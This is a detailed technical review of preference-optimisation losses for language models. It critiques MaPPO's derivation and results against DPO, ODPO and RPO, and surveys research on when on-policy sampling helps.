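The Bradley-Terry likelihood of the label is exp(r̂_w) / [exp(r̂_w) + exp(r̂_l)]. When the two are multiplied, the numerator of p cancels the denominator of the likelihood, leaving exp(r̂_w) / [exp(r̂_w) + exp(g · r̂_l)]. The negative logarithm of this is the MaPPO loss:

L_MaPPO = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − g · β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

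At g = 1 this is the DPO loss. At g = 0 the loser drops out of the loss, so training becomes a kind of supervised fine-tuning on the winner that weakens as the winner's implicit reward rises. In between, the gap scales down the push against the loser and changes the weight on the whole pair to σ(g · r̂_l − r̂_w).

In the earlier comparison, the DPO loss was lower for policy B, which made both the winner and the loser less likely, than for policy A, which made the winner more likely. The MaPPO loss is lower for policy A whenever the reward gap is below about 0.48, for any value of β.

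However, the gap does not measure how good either response is. A pair scored 0.95 and 0.91 has a gap of 0.04, and so does a pair scored 0.15 and 0.11. For both pairs, MaPPO raises the winner's probability at full strength and gives the loser almost no weight. That makes sense when both responses are good, but when both are bad, the model learns to imitate a bad response because it scored slightly higher than another. Lan and colleagues criticise DPO for overlooking the absolute size of the reward, but MaPPO does not account for it either.

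The gap also depends on how developers scale the scores. In tests with several reward models, Lan and colleagues used the logistic function to map scores to between 0 and 1. Raw scores of 0.5 and −0.5 then have a gap of 0.24, while raw scores of 4 and 3 have a gap of 0.03. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the winner wins 73% of comparisons in both cases, yet at the start of training MaPPO pushes against the losing response in the first pair about eight times as hard as in the second. Lan and colleagues emphasise that their method adds no hyperparameters. The formula adds none, but the choice of scale affects training much as a hyperparameter would.

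### The printer example

The main example in *MaPPO* is the question of how long a printer takes to print 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both responses divide 200 by 17, get 11.76 and round to 12 minutes. The reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91, a gap of 0.04. On this pair, DPO made the winning response far less likely, even though it was correct.

The table shows the losses calculated from Lan and colleagues' reported log-probabilities, with β = 0.1 (their training setting) and the instruction-tuned model as the reference.

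| Model | Winner's log-probability | Loser's log-probability | r̂_w | r̂_l | DPO loss | MaPPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | −14.3 | −43.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 | −10.72 | −39.98 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.12 |
| After MaPPO | −10.4 | −321.1 | 0.39 | −27.77 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.20 |

For the DPO-trained model, the margin is −10.72 + 39.98 = 29.26, so the DPO loss on this pair is almost zero and would barely change the model. MaPPO counts only 4% of the loser's fall, so its argument is −10.72 + 0.04 × 39.98 = −9.12. This gives a loss of about 9.1 and a weight of 0.9999 on the pair, so MaPPO would push the winner back up with nearly the maximum weight. Lan and colleagues describe MaPPO's updates as less aggressive than DPO's, but on this pair its update would be far larger, and the winner's recovery depends on that larger update.

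The MaPPO-trained model made the winner more likely than it was before training. But the loser, also a correct answer and rated almost as highly, became about 10¹²⁰ times less likely. The loss rewarded this drop. The argument for the MaPPO-trained model is 0.39 + 0.04 × 27.77 = 1.50, and 1.11 of that comes from the loser's fall. A small coefficient gives little protection when log-probabilities can drop by hundreds. On this pair at least, MaPPO protected the winner but not good responses in general.

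### Gaps in the derivation

The prior, p, lies between 0 and 1 only while the loser's implicit reward is zero or negative, although Lan and colleagues say it always does. If the policy makes the loser more likely than the reference model does, p exceeds 1. For example, p is 1.45 when both implicit rewards are 1 and the gap is 0.04.

A probability density can exceed 1 at some points, so this alone wouldn't disqualify p. But a density must have a finite total, and p's total is infinite because, for any positive gap, p approaches 1 as the loser's implicit reward falls towards minus infinity. Statisticians sometimes use such "improper" priors, but a separate factor for every pair is harder to defend. An ordinary prior enters the calculation once, so its influence shrinks as data accumulate, while the influence of MaPPO's prior grows with the dataset. In effect, MaPPO's prior changes the likelihood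 of each label. The simplest description of MaPPO is a DPO loss with a reweighted loser. According to the paper, other priors are possible but would lose the clean final formula.

The normalising constant Z(x) causes a different problem, since it doesn't cancel when the coefficients differ. At a gap of 0.04, 96% of its term remains. Lan and colleagues avoid this by leaving Z(x) out and defining the reward as β log(π/π_ref). Leaving it out makes no difference in DPO, but in MaPPO adding a constant c to both rewards raises the argument by (1 − g) · c, so the result depends on where the rewards have their zero. Setting the zero at the reference model's probability is reasonable, since near-ties then push the winner's probability above its starting value. However, without Z(x) the loss no longer follows from the penalised objective, and training isn't guaranteed to lead towards the ideal policy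 π*.

The third gap is in *MaPPO*'s claim that its optimum "guarantees a bounded, calibrated log-probability ratio", with log π(y_w | x) equal to g · log π(y_l | x) plus a constant. Its loss, −log σ(u), keeps falling as u grows, as the DPO loss does. For any g above 0, u can grow without bound because the loser's log-probability has no lower limit. An optimum for a single pair exists only when g is 0, and there the policy gives the winner a probability of 1. In the printer example, u could then reach at most 1.43 and the loss could fall no lower than 0.21. This optimum is bounded, but the policy has collapsed onto one response, which the KL penalty is supposed to prevent.

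The mistake is in the step from a zero gradient to the formula. Lan and colleagues set the bracket in the gradient to zero for each pair. If a model could adjust every response's logit freely, this would require the winner to have a probability of 1/(1 − g), which is above 1 for any gap g between 0 and 1. They then treat the equation as if it held at all weights, which lets them remove the gradient signs. The same steps applied to DPO give a constant log-ratio, which would be just as bounded, yet the paper says DPO has no bound.

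A further result gives upper limits on how fast the gradient can change, with a factor of 1 + g for MaPPO and 2 for DPO. The proof treats the weight on each pair as fixed, although the weight changes during training. A smaller upper limit also doesn't show that the gradient actually changes more slowly, so the case for MaPPO rests on its experiments.

### Results on the main benchmarks

Lan and colleagues trained seven instruction-tuned models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model generated eight responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a public reward model picked the best as the winner and the worst as the loser. In the offline setting, the starting model generated all the responses. In the iterative setting, training had three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and new responses from the current model.

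The same reward model chose the pairs and supplied the gaps, so MaPPO used no extra source of information, only scores that DPO's pipeline calculates and then discards. On eight H100 GPUs, each method took 14 seconds per batch for training and 39 seconds for scoring. Using MaPPO on existing human-labelled data would require one additional scoring pass. Pairing the best of eight responses with the worst makes the gaps as wide as the samples allow, so these training sets probably had fewer near-ties than random pairing would have produced.

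The table gives win rates on two benchmarks, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions and compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems and compares the model's answers with those of an earlier GPT-4.

| Model | AlpacaEval, offline: DPO → MaPPO | AlpacaEval, iterative: DPO → MaPPO | Arena-Hard, offline: DPO → MaPPO | Arena-Hard, iterative: DPO → MaPPO |
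|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18.2 → 30.6 | 17.1 → 33.3 | 14.2 → 18.4 | 14.3 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.5 → 28.4 | 29.5 → 32.7 | 22.4 → 29.5 | 25.6 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.7 → 19.4 | 17.9 → 19.8 | 11.6 → 15.3 | 12.1 → 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 20.2 → 26.7 | 19.7 → 26.0 | 29.2 → 35.1 | 36.6 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 → 38.2 | 33.8 → 39.1 | 45.5 → 59.2 | 46.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.8 → 44.9 | 45.1 → 48.9 | 52.3 → 59.1 | 54.5 → 62.1 |
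| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.3 → 51.7 | 51.1 → 58.7 | 81.4 → 87.1 | 86.0 → 89.8 |

MaPPO scored higher in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in the iterative setting, whose Arena-Hard score fell by 0.8 points, which is within the benchmark's uncertainty of about ±1.5 points. Standard errors on AlpacaEval were between 1.0 and 1.7 points, so the smallest gain there, 0.6 points, means little, but most of the others are several times larger. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers rated from 1 to 10, the changes ranged from −0.09 to +0.67.

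The gains don't come from longer answers. In the iterative setting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average answer length fell from about 3,200 to 3,100 tokens.

### Does it work for the stated reason?

If MaPPO works as intended, it should help most with near-ties. Lan and colleagues tested this on held-out pairs grouped by reward gap, comparing each response's average log-probability per token before and after training. Their "squeezing rate" is the share of pairs in which both winner and loser became less likely. It doesn't measure where the lost probability went, so it covers only half of the squeezing effect.

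| Reward gap | Method | Winner's average change | Loser's average change | Both fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | DPO | −0.183 | −0.435 | 75.9% |
| 0 to 0.1 | MaPPO | +0.030 | −0.076 | 22.6% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | DPO | −0.156 | −0.503 | 55.4% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | MaPPO | −0.008 | −0.249 | 15.5% |

This is good evidence for the mechanism. For near-ties, a typical token of the winner became about 17% less likely under DPO and 3% more likely under MaPPO. The loser's average decline was also much smaller, so the extreme fall in the printer example may not be typical. The two methods became more alike at larger gaps, as the formula predicts.

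A companion test is less informative. Lan and colleagues measured gradients at the initial checkpoint and found that MaPPO reduces the gradient on the loser by 94.4% in the group with the smallest gaps and by 23.5% in the group with the largest. If that checkpoint is also the reference model, the weight on every pair is 0.5 under both methods, and the reduction equals one minus the average gap (weighted by gradient size) whether or not the method helps.

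Mathematics is a more practical check, because two correct solutions can easily form a near-tie. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81.7% before preference training. Offline DPO reduced this to 71.3%, while MaPPO kept it at 80.1%. In the iterative setting, Qwen scored 73.2% with DPO and 82.0% with MaPPO. For Llama 3 8B, DPO instead raised the score from 73.4% to 75.5%, and MaPPO raised it to 79.5%. But on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Llama scored lower with iterative MaPPO (28.8%) than with iterative DPO (29.8%).

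### Other reward models and direct comparisons

MaPPO relies on reward scores, so it could fail when the scores are poor. Lan and colleagues repeated the iterative experiment for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B with four reward models, including one that ranked sixth from the bottom on the RewardBench leaderboard. MaPPO improved on DPO in all 16 comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With the weak reward model, it raised Qwen's AlpacaEval score from 27.8 to 29.8 and Llama's from 11.2 to 15.8.

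The largest gain, a 14.7-point rise in Qwen's Arena-Hard score, came with the main reward model. With the other three, the score rose by only 3.7 to 4.9 points. The choice of reward model also sometimes mattered more than the choice of loss. Llama scored 25.6 on AlpacaEval with plain DPO and a different reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, but only 15.8 with MaPPO and the weak reward model. With MaPPO and the main reward model, it scored 32.7.

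Both benchmarks compare each model with GPT-4, whereas a direct comparison between the DPO and MaPPO models gives a smaller difference. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the results were:

| Qwen2.5 model | MaPPO's win rate against DPO | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.7% | 1.3 |
| 3B | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| 7B | 52.9% | 1.7 |
| 14B | 53.7% | 1.7 |

Three of the four results are slightly more than two standard errors above 50%. The result for the 7-billion-parameter model, which had some of the largest benchmark gains, is only 1.6 standard errors above. All four favour MaPPO, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole set, but the advantage is only about three points.

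Human raters saw a larger difference. Five people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the majority chose MaPPO's answer in 59.4% of cases (±3 points). The prompts came from "the prompt set", which is also the paper's name for its training prompts. If the two sets are the same, the raters judged answers to questions the models had trained on, and MaPPO's advantage on new questions could be smaller.

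### Plug-in versions and a missing control

Lan and colleagues also add the gap to IPO, SimPO and CPO, each time by multiplying the loser's log-probability term by g. They tested the results on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Loss | AlpacaEval: original → with gap | Arena-Hard: original → with gap | MT-Bench: original → with gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 25.2 → 32.8 | 64.2 → 69.5 | 9.02 → 8.94 |
| IPO | 27.8 → 28.8 | 53.0 → 64.4 | 8.83 → 8.84 |
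| CPO | 32.9 → 33.7 | 47.6 → 54.1 | 8.62 → 8.68 |

The same change has different consequences in each formula. SimPO and CPO have no reference model, so their rewards are log-probabilities, which can never be positive. In SimPO, when the gap is 0, the argument of the sigmoid therefore can't exceed −γ. With γ = 1, the setting used here, the weight on the pair never drops below 0.73. Near-ties thus become ordinary fine-tuning on the winner, with a strong push that lasts throughout training instead of easing off as it does in MaPPO. IPO's squared loss has a finite target, so the plug-in version of IPO comes closest to the bounded optimum that the paper claims for MaPPO.

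MaPPO can also be combined with Ren and Sutherland's remedy for the squeezing effect, which is to fine-tune on rejected responses first. On Qwen2.5 7B in the iterative setting, the remedy alone raised AlpacaEval from 33.8 to 51.4 but lowered Arena-Hard from 46.9 to 33.5. Adding MaPPO brought the scores to 55.8 and 43.5. The remedy's large and opposite effects on the two benchmarks are a reason not to rely on either alone.

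These experiments do not include a comparison with a constant coefficient. *DPO-Shift* uses MaPPO's loss with the same coefficient on the loser for every pair, either fixed or following a schedule. In its one-step analysis, a coefficient below 1 makes the winner more likely than DPO would when the gradients of winner and loser point in similar directions. This condition held for 71% of test pairs from UltraFeedback. However, the lower coefficient usually shrinks the margin between winner and loser.

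It was hard to choose a good constant value for the coefficient. When Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B were trained on UltraFeedback's own responses, every fixed coefficient from 0.5 to 0.75 gave a lower MT-Bench score than DPO. Coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9 raised Llama's score from 6.51 to between 6.64 and 6.74, but no fixed coefficient raised Qwen's. With a coefficient of 1.05, Llama produced unreadable text.

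These results suggest that weakening the push on every loser isn't enough to explain MaPPO's gains, but the two papers used different pairs and mostly different models. Lan and colleagues neither cite *DPO-Shift* nor test a constant equal to their average gap. They argue in their appendix that changing the prior amounts to changing the reward model, so testing several reward models also tests a family of alternative priors. That family can't include a constant coefficient, because two responses with equal scores always have a gap of 0. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from adjusting the coefficient for each pair.

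There also appear to be no independent replications. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) has a chapter on MaPPO, but it is the doctoral dissertation of the method's first author and covers much of the same material.

### An offset in place of a coefficient

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add the score difference to the margin instead of multiplying the loser's reward by it. Their method, ODPO, uses

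L_ODPO = −log σ(m − α · f(score of winner − score of loser))

where m is DPO's margin, f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. Both implicit rewards keep the same coefficient, so Z(x) still cancels. Amini and colleagues describe the offset as a lead that the winner must have over the loser, with a longer lead for a clearer win.

In the ODPO experiments, however, f is the logarithm, which is negative for score differences below 1. With α = 1 and a score difference of g, the loss simplifies to log(1 + g · e^(−m)). For a gap of 0.04, the offset is −3.2, so ODPO requires a smaller lead than DPO. At the start of training, the weight on this pair is 0.04 instead of 0.5. ODPO with a logarithm therefore reduces the weight on the whole pair when the scores are close, whereas MaPPO reduces only the loser's. This explains why, on film reviews, the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8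 at a KL divergence of 0.4, while the unscaled difference needed a divergence of about 1.

Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO across many values of β and identified the runs on the Pareto front, meaning that no other run had both a higher reward and a lower KL divergence. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews, ODPO produced all the runs on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. When the task was to reduce toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. The gap was smaller with 10,000 pairs. ODPO's advantage was clearest when data were scarce, as expected if scores add information to each pair.

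The evidence from summarisation is weaker. ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of head-to-head comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%.

### Matching the score difference

Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) goes further by training the policy until its margin matches the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Nvidia's researchers introduced it in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), where a reward model had ranked most of the preference data. They argue that DPO widens the margin regardless of the difference in quality, and so overfits and "unlearns" good responses that were rejected. This is the near-tie problem that motivates MaPPO. Three rounds of RPO produced the final version of the 340-billion-parameter chat model.

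*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) generalises this by letting the loss be any measure of distance between the margin and the target. Different choices give existing methods such as DPO. With squared distance, the loss is (m − g)², which resembles IPO with a separate target for each pair.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs. Matching score differences has a theoretical advantage over MaPPO's coefficient. If the margin equals the reward difference for every pair of responses, the implicit rewards equal the reward model's scores up to a constant for each prompt, and the policy is exactly π*. The differences must be on the original scale, because compressing the scores to between 0 and 1 changes the target. The drawback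 is that the policy also copies the reward model's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) is a more recent attempt to combine labels with ratings.

The printer pair shows how differently these losses behave. "Push" here is the initial force on each response's log-probability, in multiples of β.

| Method | Push on winner | Push on loser | Loss after DPO training | Loss after MaPPO training |
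|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 up | 0.50 down | about 0 | about 0 |
| MaPPO | 0.50 up | 0.02 down | 9.12 | 0.20 |
| ODPO, logarithmic offset | 0.04 up | 0.04 down | about 0 | about 0 |
| RPO, squared distance | 0.08 up | 0.08 down | 854 | 791 |

RPO would penalise both trained models heavily, because their margins of 29.3 and 28.2 are far above the target of 0.04. It would raise the loser's probability again, which MaPPO never does. But RPO and ODPO depend only on the margin, so neither prevents the probabilities of the winner and loser from falling together. Of the four losses, only MaPPO's distinguishes a model that preserved the winner's probability from one that let it fall.

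Lan and colleagues compared MaPPO with RPO on Qwen2.5 7B, using the same prompts, reward model and training budget. Offline RPO barely improved on DPO, scoring 32.8 on AlpacaEval and 46.2 on Arena-Hard, while MaPPO scored 38.2 and 59.2. With iterative training, RPO did much better on Arena-Hard, scoring 56.7, compared with 46.9 for DPO and 61.6 for MaPPO. RPO, which uses the same reward scores as MaPPO, therefore achieved two thirds of MaPPO's gain over DPO on that benchmark. The paper is also inconsistent about whether RPO can work online. One appendix says it can't, but another reports running it in repeated rounds, as Nvidia had already done.

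PPO, a conventional reinforcement learning method, uses the scores directly as rewards. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 48.1 on AlpacaEval and 57.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 48.9 and 62.1 for iterative MaPPO. The AlpacaEval difference is smaller than the standard error of 1.15. MaPPO has a clearer advantage in training time, taking 14 seconds per batch compared with 55 for PPO.

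## When to sample from the model being trained

Fresh samples helped some models in the MaPPO experiments but not others. With plain DPO, generating new responses for each round instead of all at the start raised Llama 3 8B's AlpacaEval score by seven points but lowered Mistral 7B's by about one. Generating new samples takes time and hardware, and whether it is worthwhile depends largely on how often the model already produces good responses and what other data the developer could use.

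### Two studies from 2024

Tajwar and colleagues designed rewards to control which responses were best. In one test, the reward rose as responses got shorter, so the best responses were ones the starting model almost never wrote. In another, the reward was highest at 203 tokens, the average length in the data. They trained with PPO and varied how many responses the model generated before each refresh, from 64 to 256. Refreshing more often reached a higher true reward in fewer updates when short responses were best, but made almost no difference when average length was best.

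All the methods did about equally well in the average-length test. On-policy DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO in the two tests where the best responses were rare. The source of the samples mattered most in the third test, where short responses were best and most of the stored preference data also looked unlike the model's own outputs.

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it uses a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them to train a fresh copy of the starting model with the IPO loss. On most of their tasks, this did little better than ordinary offline training, even though only the order of the data differed from the online run. On a dataset of chatbot comparisons, it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, which is encouraging for semi-online DPO, where the samples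 come from slightly old weights.

Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. Tang and colleagues sampled a dataset from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, but offline training on it improved only slightly on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Most of these experiments used models with 770 million parameters. With models of up to 11 billion parameters, shuffled data came closer to the online result on two of three tasks, while the gap for ordinary offline data shrank more slowly.

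### Coverage with two outputs

Suppose a prompt has two possible outputs. The starting model produces the good one 1% of the time, while the ideal policy would produce each half the time. DPO can learn only from pairs that contain both outputs, because two copies of the same output have a margin of zero. If the starting model generates both members of each pair, only 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs are useful.

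| Probability of the good output | Pairs containing both outputs | Pairs needed for 100 useful ones | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (starting model) | 1.98% | about 5,050 | 25.3 |
| 20% (partly trained) | 32% | about 313 | 1.6 |
| 50% (ideal policy) | 50% | 200 | 1 |

The last column gives C, the measure of coverage that Kim and colleagues use. They describe each response by a list of numerical features. For each weighted combination of these features, they divide its variance under the ideal policy by its variance under the source of the samples. C is the largest such ratio, so a high C means poor coverage. With two outputs, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the good output, and C for the starting model is 0.25/0.0099, or about 25.

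A modest improvement in the policy can therefore make the next batch far more informative. Raising the probability of the good output from 1% to 20% cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of 16.

### How much on-policy sampling can save

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, and training minimises the DPO loss on that batch, with the original model as the reference throughout. If the first batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to the ideal one, where coverage is better, so the next batch of the same size reduces the error further. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

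Let ε be the remaining distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones, and let R be an upper limit on that distance at the start. C is now the worst coverage of any policy within distance R of the ideal. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the number of pairs needed is

samples from the starting model only: at least C / ε²

on-policy DPO: the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R² / ε²

The paper's introduction gives only the coverage term for on-policy DPO, in the form C · ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000, which suggests that on-policy DPO needs over 2,000 times fewer preference pairs than a learner limited to the starting model's samples. The other term, R²/ε², can make this reduction much smaller. For example, if R = 10 and C = 22,000 (about e¹⁰, in line with the exponential growth in the paper's hardest example), the limited learner needs 220 million pairs.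 For on-policy DPO, the coverage term is about 150,000 but R²/ε² is a million, so the reduction is 220 times. The omitted constants are large, so these figures show growth rates and can't be used to decide how many pairs to collect.

If C is smaller than R², the formulas no longer show an advantage for on-policy sampling. This fits the average-length test of Tajwar and colleagues, in which good responses were already common and refreshing the samples made little difference.

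The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes linear softmax policies, which multiply each response's starting probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features and then rescale. Training changes only the weights, and the ideal policy must belong to this family. The proof also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, using the true reward, and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. A neural network's features change as it trains, and a reward model's labels contain errors, so the theorem is at best a guide to what happens in practice.

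Batches must also meet a minimum size that grows with C. In the two-output example, a batch of 20 pairs from the starting model has a 67% chance of containing no useful pair. On-policy sampling can't improve coverage if the model learns nothing from the first round. Under a slightly stronger condition on how coverage improves, the analysis supports using large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters, with smaller ones in between.

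The offline bound applies only to the hardest cases for a learner whose samples all come from the starting model. If another model generated the stored responses, C in the formula is replaced by that model's coverage, which may be better.

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on Llama 3 8B, which had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 32.0 before training. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised the score to 41.3, and three on-policy rounds raised it to 45.4. Off-policy DPO therefore achieved most of the improvement without fresh samples, and it did slightly better on three of the six tests of general ability. On Reddit summaries, the off-policy run reused the pairs from the first on-policy round. It stopped improving early and then got worse, while the on-policy run improved quickly.

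On-policy samples made a larger difference for preference distillation, which trains on a reward model's predicted preference probabilities instead of winner and loser labels. It scored 44.0 with them and 36.5 without. In theory, distillation also learns faster than DPO because it avoids the randomness of individual labels, but the reward model's errors still limit how well it can do.

### A sampler that needs only two rounds

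Purely on-policy sampling still has to get through the first round with whatever coverage the starting model has. Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid sampler that avoids this by adding pairs from a fixed distribution, which they compute before training. They borrow the idea of a G-optimal design from statistics, where it means choosing measurements so that the largest prediction uncertainty is as small as possible. The procedure is:

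1. For each prompt, find the mix of responses that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response.
2. Use the same criterion across all prompts to decide how often each prompt should appear.
3. Draw half the batch from this fixed design and half from the current policy, then label the pairs and minimise the DPO loss.
4. Repeat step 3 once with the updated policy.

In the two-output example, the design would draw each output half the time, so half of its pairs would contain both outputs. At least a quarter of the first batch would then be useful, compared with 2% from the starting model alone. The number of pairs required grows in proportion to d · R²/ε², where d is the number of features, and no longer depends on C, so the method is most attractive when the starting model's coverage is very poor.

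Step 1 is the obstacle for language models because it requires an optimal mix over every possible response to every prompt. A practical version would have to choose from a limited pool of candidates, and the paper's experiments don't include such a version. HyPO, an earlier hybrid, is easier to run because it applies the preference loss to stored pairs and uses fresh samples only for the KL penalty.

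### When the frequency of pairs decides the outcome

Good coverage is not enough if the model can't represent the ideal policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine what DPO learns in that case, assuming unlimited data, correct Bradley-Terry labels and perfect optimisation. Their starting point is that DPO then minimises

the sum over pairs of n(pair) · KL(true preference probability ‖ probability implied by the policy)

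where n(pair) is how often the dataset compares those two responses. If some policy in the model's range matches every preference probability, each term can reach zero and the frequencies don't matter. If no policy does, DPO has to compromise, and common pairs count for more than rare ones. Statisticians call such an estimator misspecified.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. Raising the probability of either the best or the middle response relative to the worst therefore lowers the other relative to the worst. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third. The table shows the policy that minimises the DPO loss at β = 1 for each of three datasets.

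| Comparisons in the data | Best response | Middle response | Worst response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| Middle against worst only | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| Best against middle only | 51% | 19% | 31% | 2.20 |
| All three pairs equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 2.17 |

Training mainly on comparisons between the middle and worst of the three responses makes the best one much less likely and leaves the model worse than it was, even though every label is correct and the starting policy covers all three responses equally well. This happens whenever these comparisons make up more than two thirds of the pairs and the rest compare the best response with the middle one. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

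The source of the samples matters here because it determines how often each kind of pair appears. The starting policy would generate the three kinds equally often, so with on-policy sampling, training would at least start in the right direction. A dataset from weaker models might contain many comparisons between mediocre and bad answers and few that involve an excellent one. But on-policy sampling doesn't guarantee that training will continue in the right direction, because the frequencies change as the policy does.

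A real language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but it has vastly more possible responses, so some misspecification is likely, though its size in practice is unknown. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each response in the dataset an extra trainable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. After AuxDPO training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. The gain is large, but it doesn't prove that misspecification limited DPO's performance.

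### Three models that needed different data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice...?*, trained three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. Llama-3 8B had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, while Zephyr 7B and Phi-2 (2.7B) had received only supervised fine-tuning. The off-policy pairs were UltraFeedback's own responses. For the on-policy pairs, the current model generated two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model, labelled both sets.

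The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores, with the change produced by the latest round in brackets.

| Training data | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 (+3.14) | 20.77 (+12.65) | 5.97 (+0.16) |
| On-policy | 34.04 (+9.45) | 13.70 (+5.58) | 4.21 (−1.60) |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 (+0.10) | 23.77 (+3.00) | 6.44 (+0.47) |
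| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 (+12.84) | 33.28 (+12.51) | 4.92 (−1.05) |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 (+2.32) | 22.22 (+8.52) | 5.73 (+1.52) |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 (+10.48) | 19.16 (+5.46) | 5.55 (+1.34) |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses than from UltraFeedback. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from UltraFeedback in the first round, but after that round, training on its own responses added 12.51 points, compared with 3.00 for more training on UltraFeedback. Using its own responses first and UltraFeedback second left Zephyr 11 points lower than the reverse order. The Phi-2 results are much weaker evidence, because most of the differences between its runs could be chance. With 805 questions, a score near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

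AlpacaEval consists mainly of general instructions, and the best source of preference data may differ for other tasks. Li and Khashabi found that on-policy data worked better for mathematics and coding, while off-policy data worked better for open-ended writing.

### Injection, fine-tuning and a test for the boundary

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned little about what the judge prefers and rarely generates good responses, so it benefits most from diverse data. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already generate good responses and benefits most from high-quality data. On this account, Llama-3 started in the fine-tuning stage, the first off-policy round moved Zephyr into it, and Phi-2 never reached it.

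Zephyr was also trained on pairs generated by Llama-3, to separate the effects of these properties from the effect of which model wrote the responses. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr, and better but less diverse than UltraFeedback's. Training on them in the first round added 5.41 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own responses. Training on them after an off-policy round added 8.55 points, much more than a second round on UltraFeedback.

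This supports the idea that quality matters more later, but closeness to the current policy seems to matter too. Zephyr's own responses added 12.51 points at that stage, even though Llama-3, the other model that wrote pairs, had a higher AlpacaEval score (24.6 against 20.8). The measure of diversity is also narrow, because it tracks how differently the model rates the winner and loser in a pair, not how wide a range of responses the dataset contains.

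A developer can check which stage a model is in before paying for a full round:

1. Take a sample of prompts from the stored dataset (2,000 in the experiments) and have the current model write two responses to each.
2. Put these beside the two stored responses to the same prompt.
3. Ask the preference model to judge all four pairings of a new response with a stored one.
4. Count the wins. If the stored responses win more often, train on them. Otherwise, train on the model's own responses.

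Sun and colleagues estimate that the test takes 3.2% of the computation of one pass of DPO training. At the start, Llama-3's responses won 62% of comparisons against the stored responses, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's share rose to 66% after its off-policy round, and the test correctly switched to favouring on-policy data. (The paper's formula for this score counts the stored responses' wins, but the results make sense only if the score is the model's own share.) With Qwen2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B included, the test picked the better data source in 14 of 15 cases.

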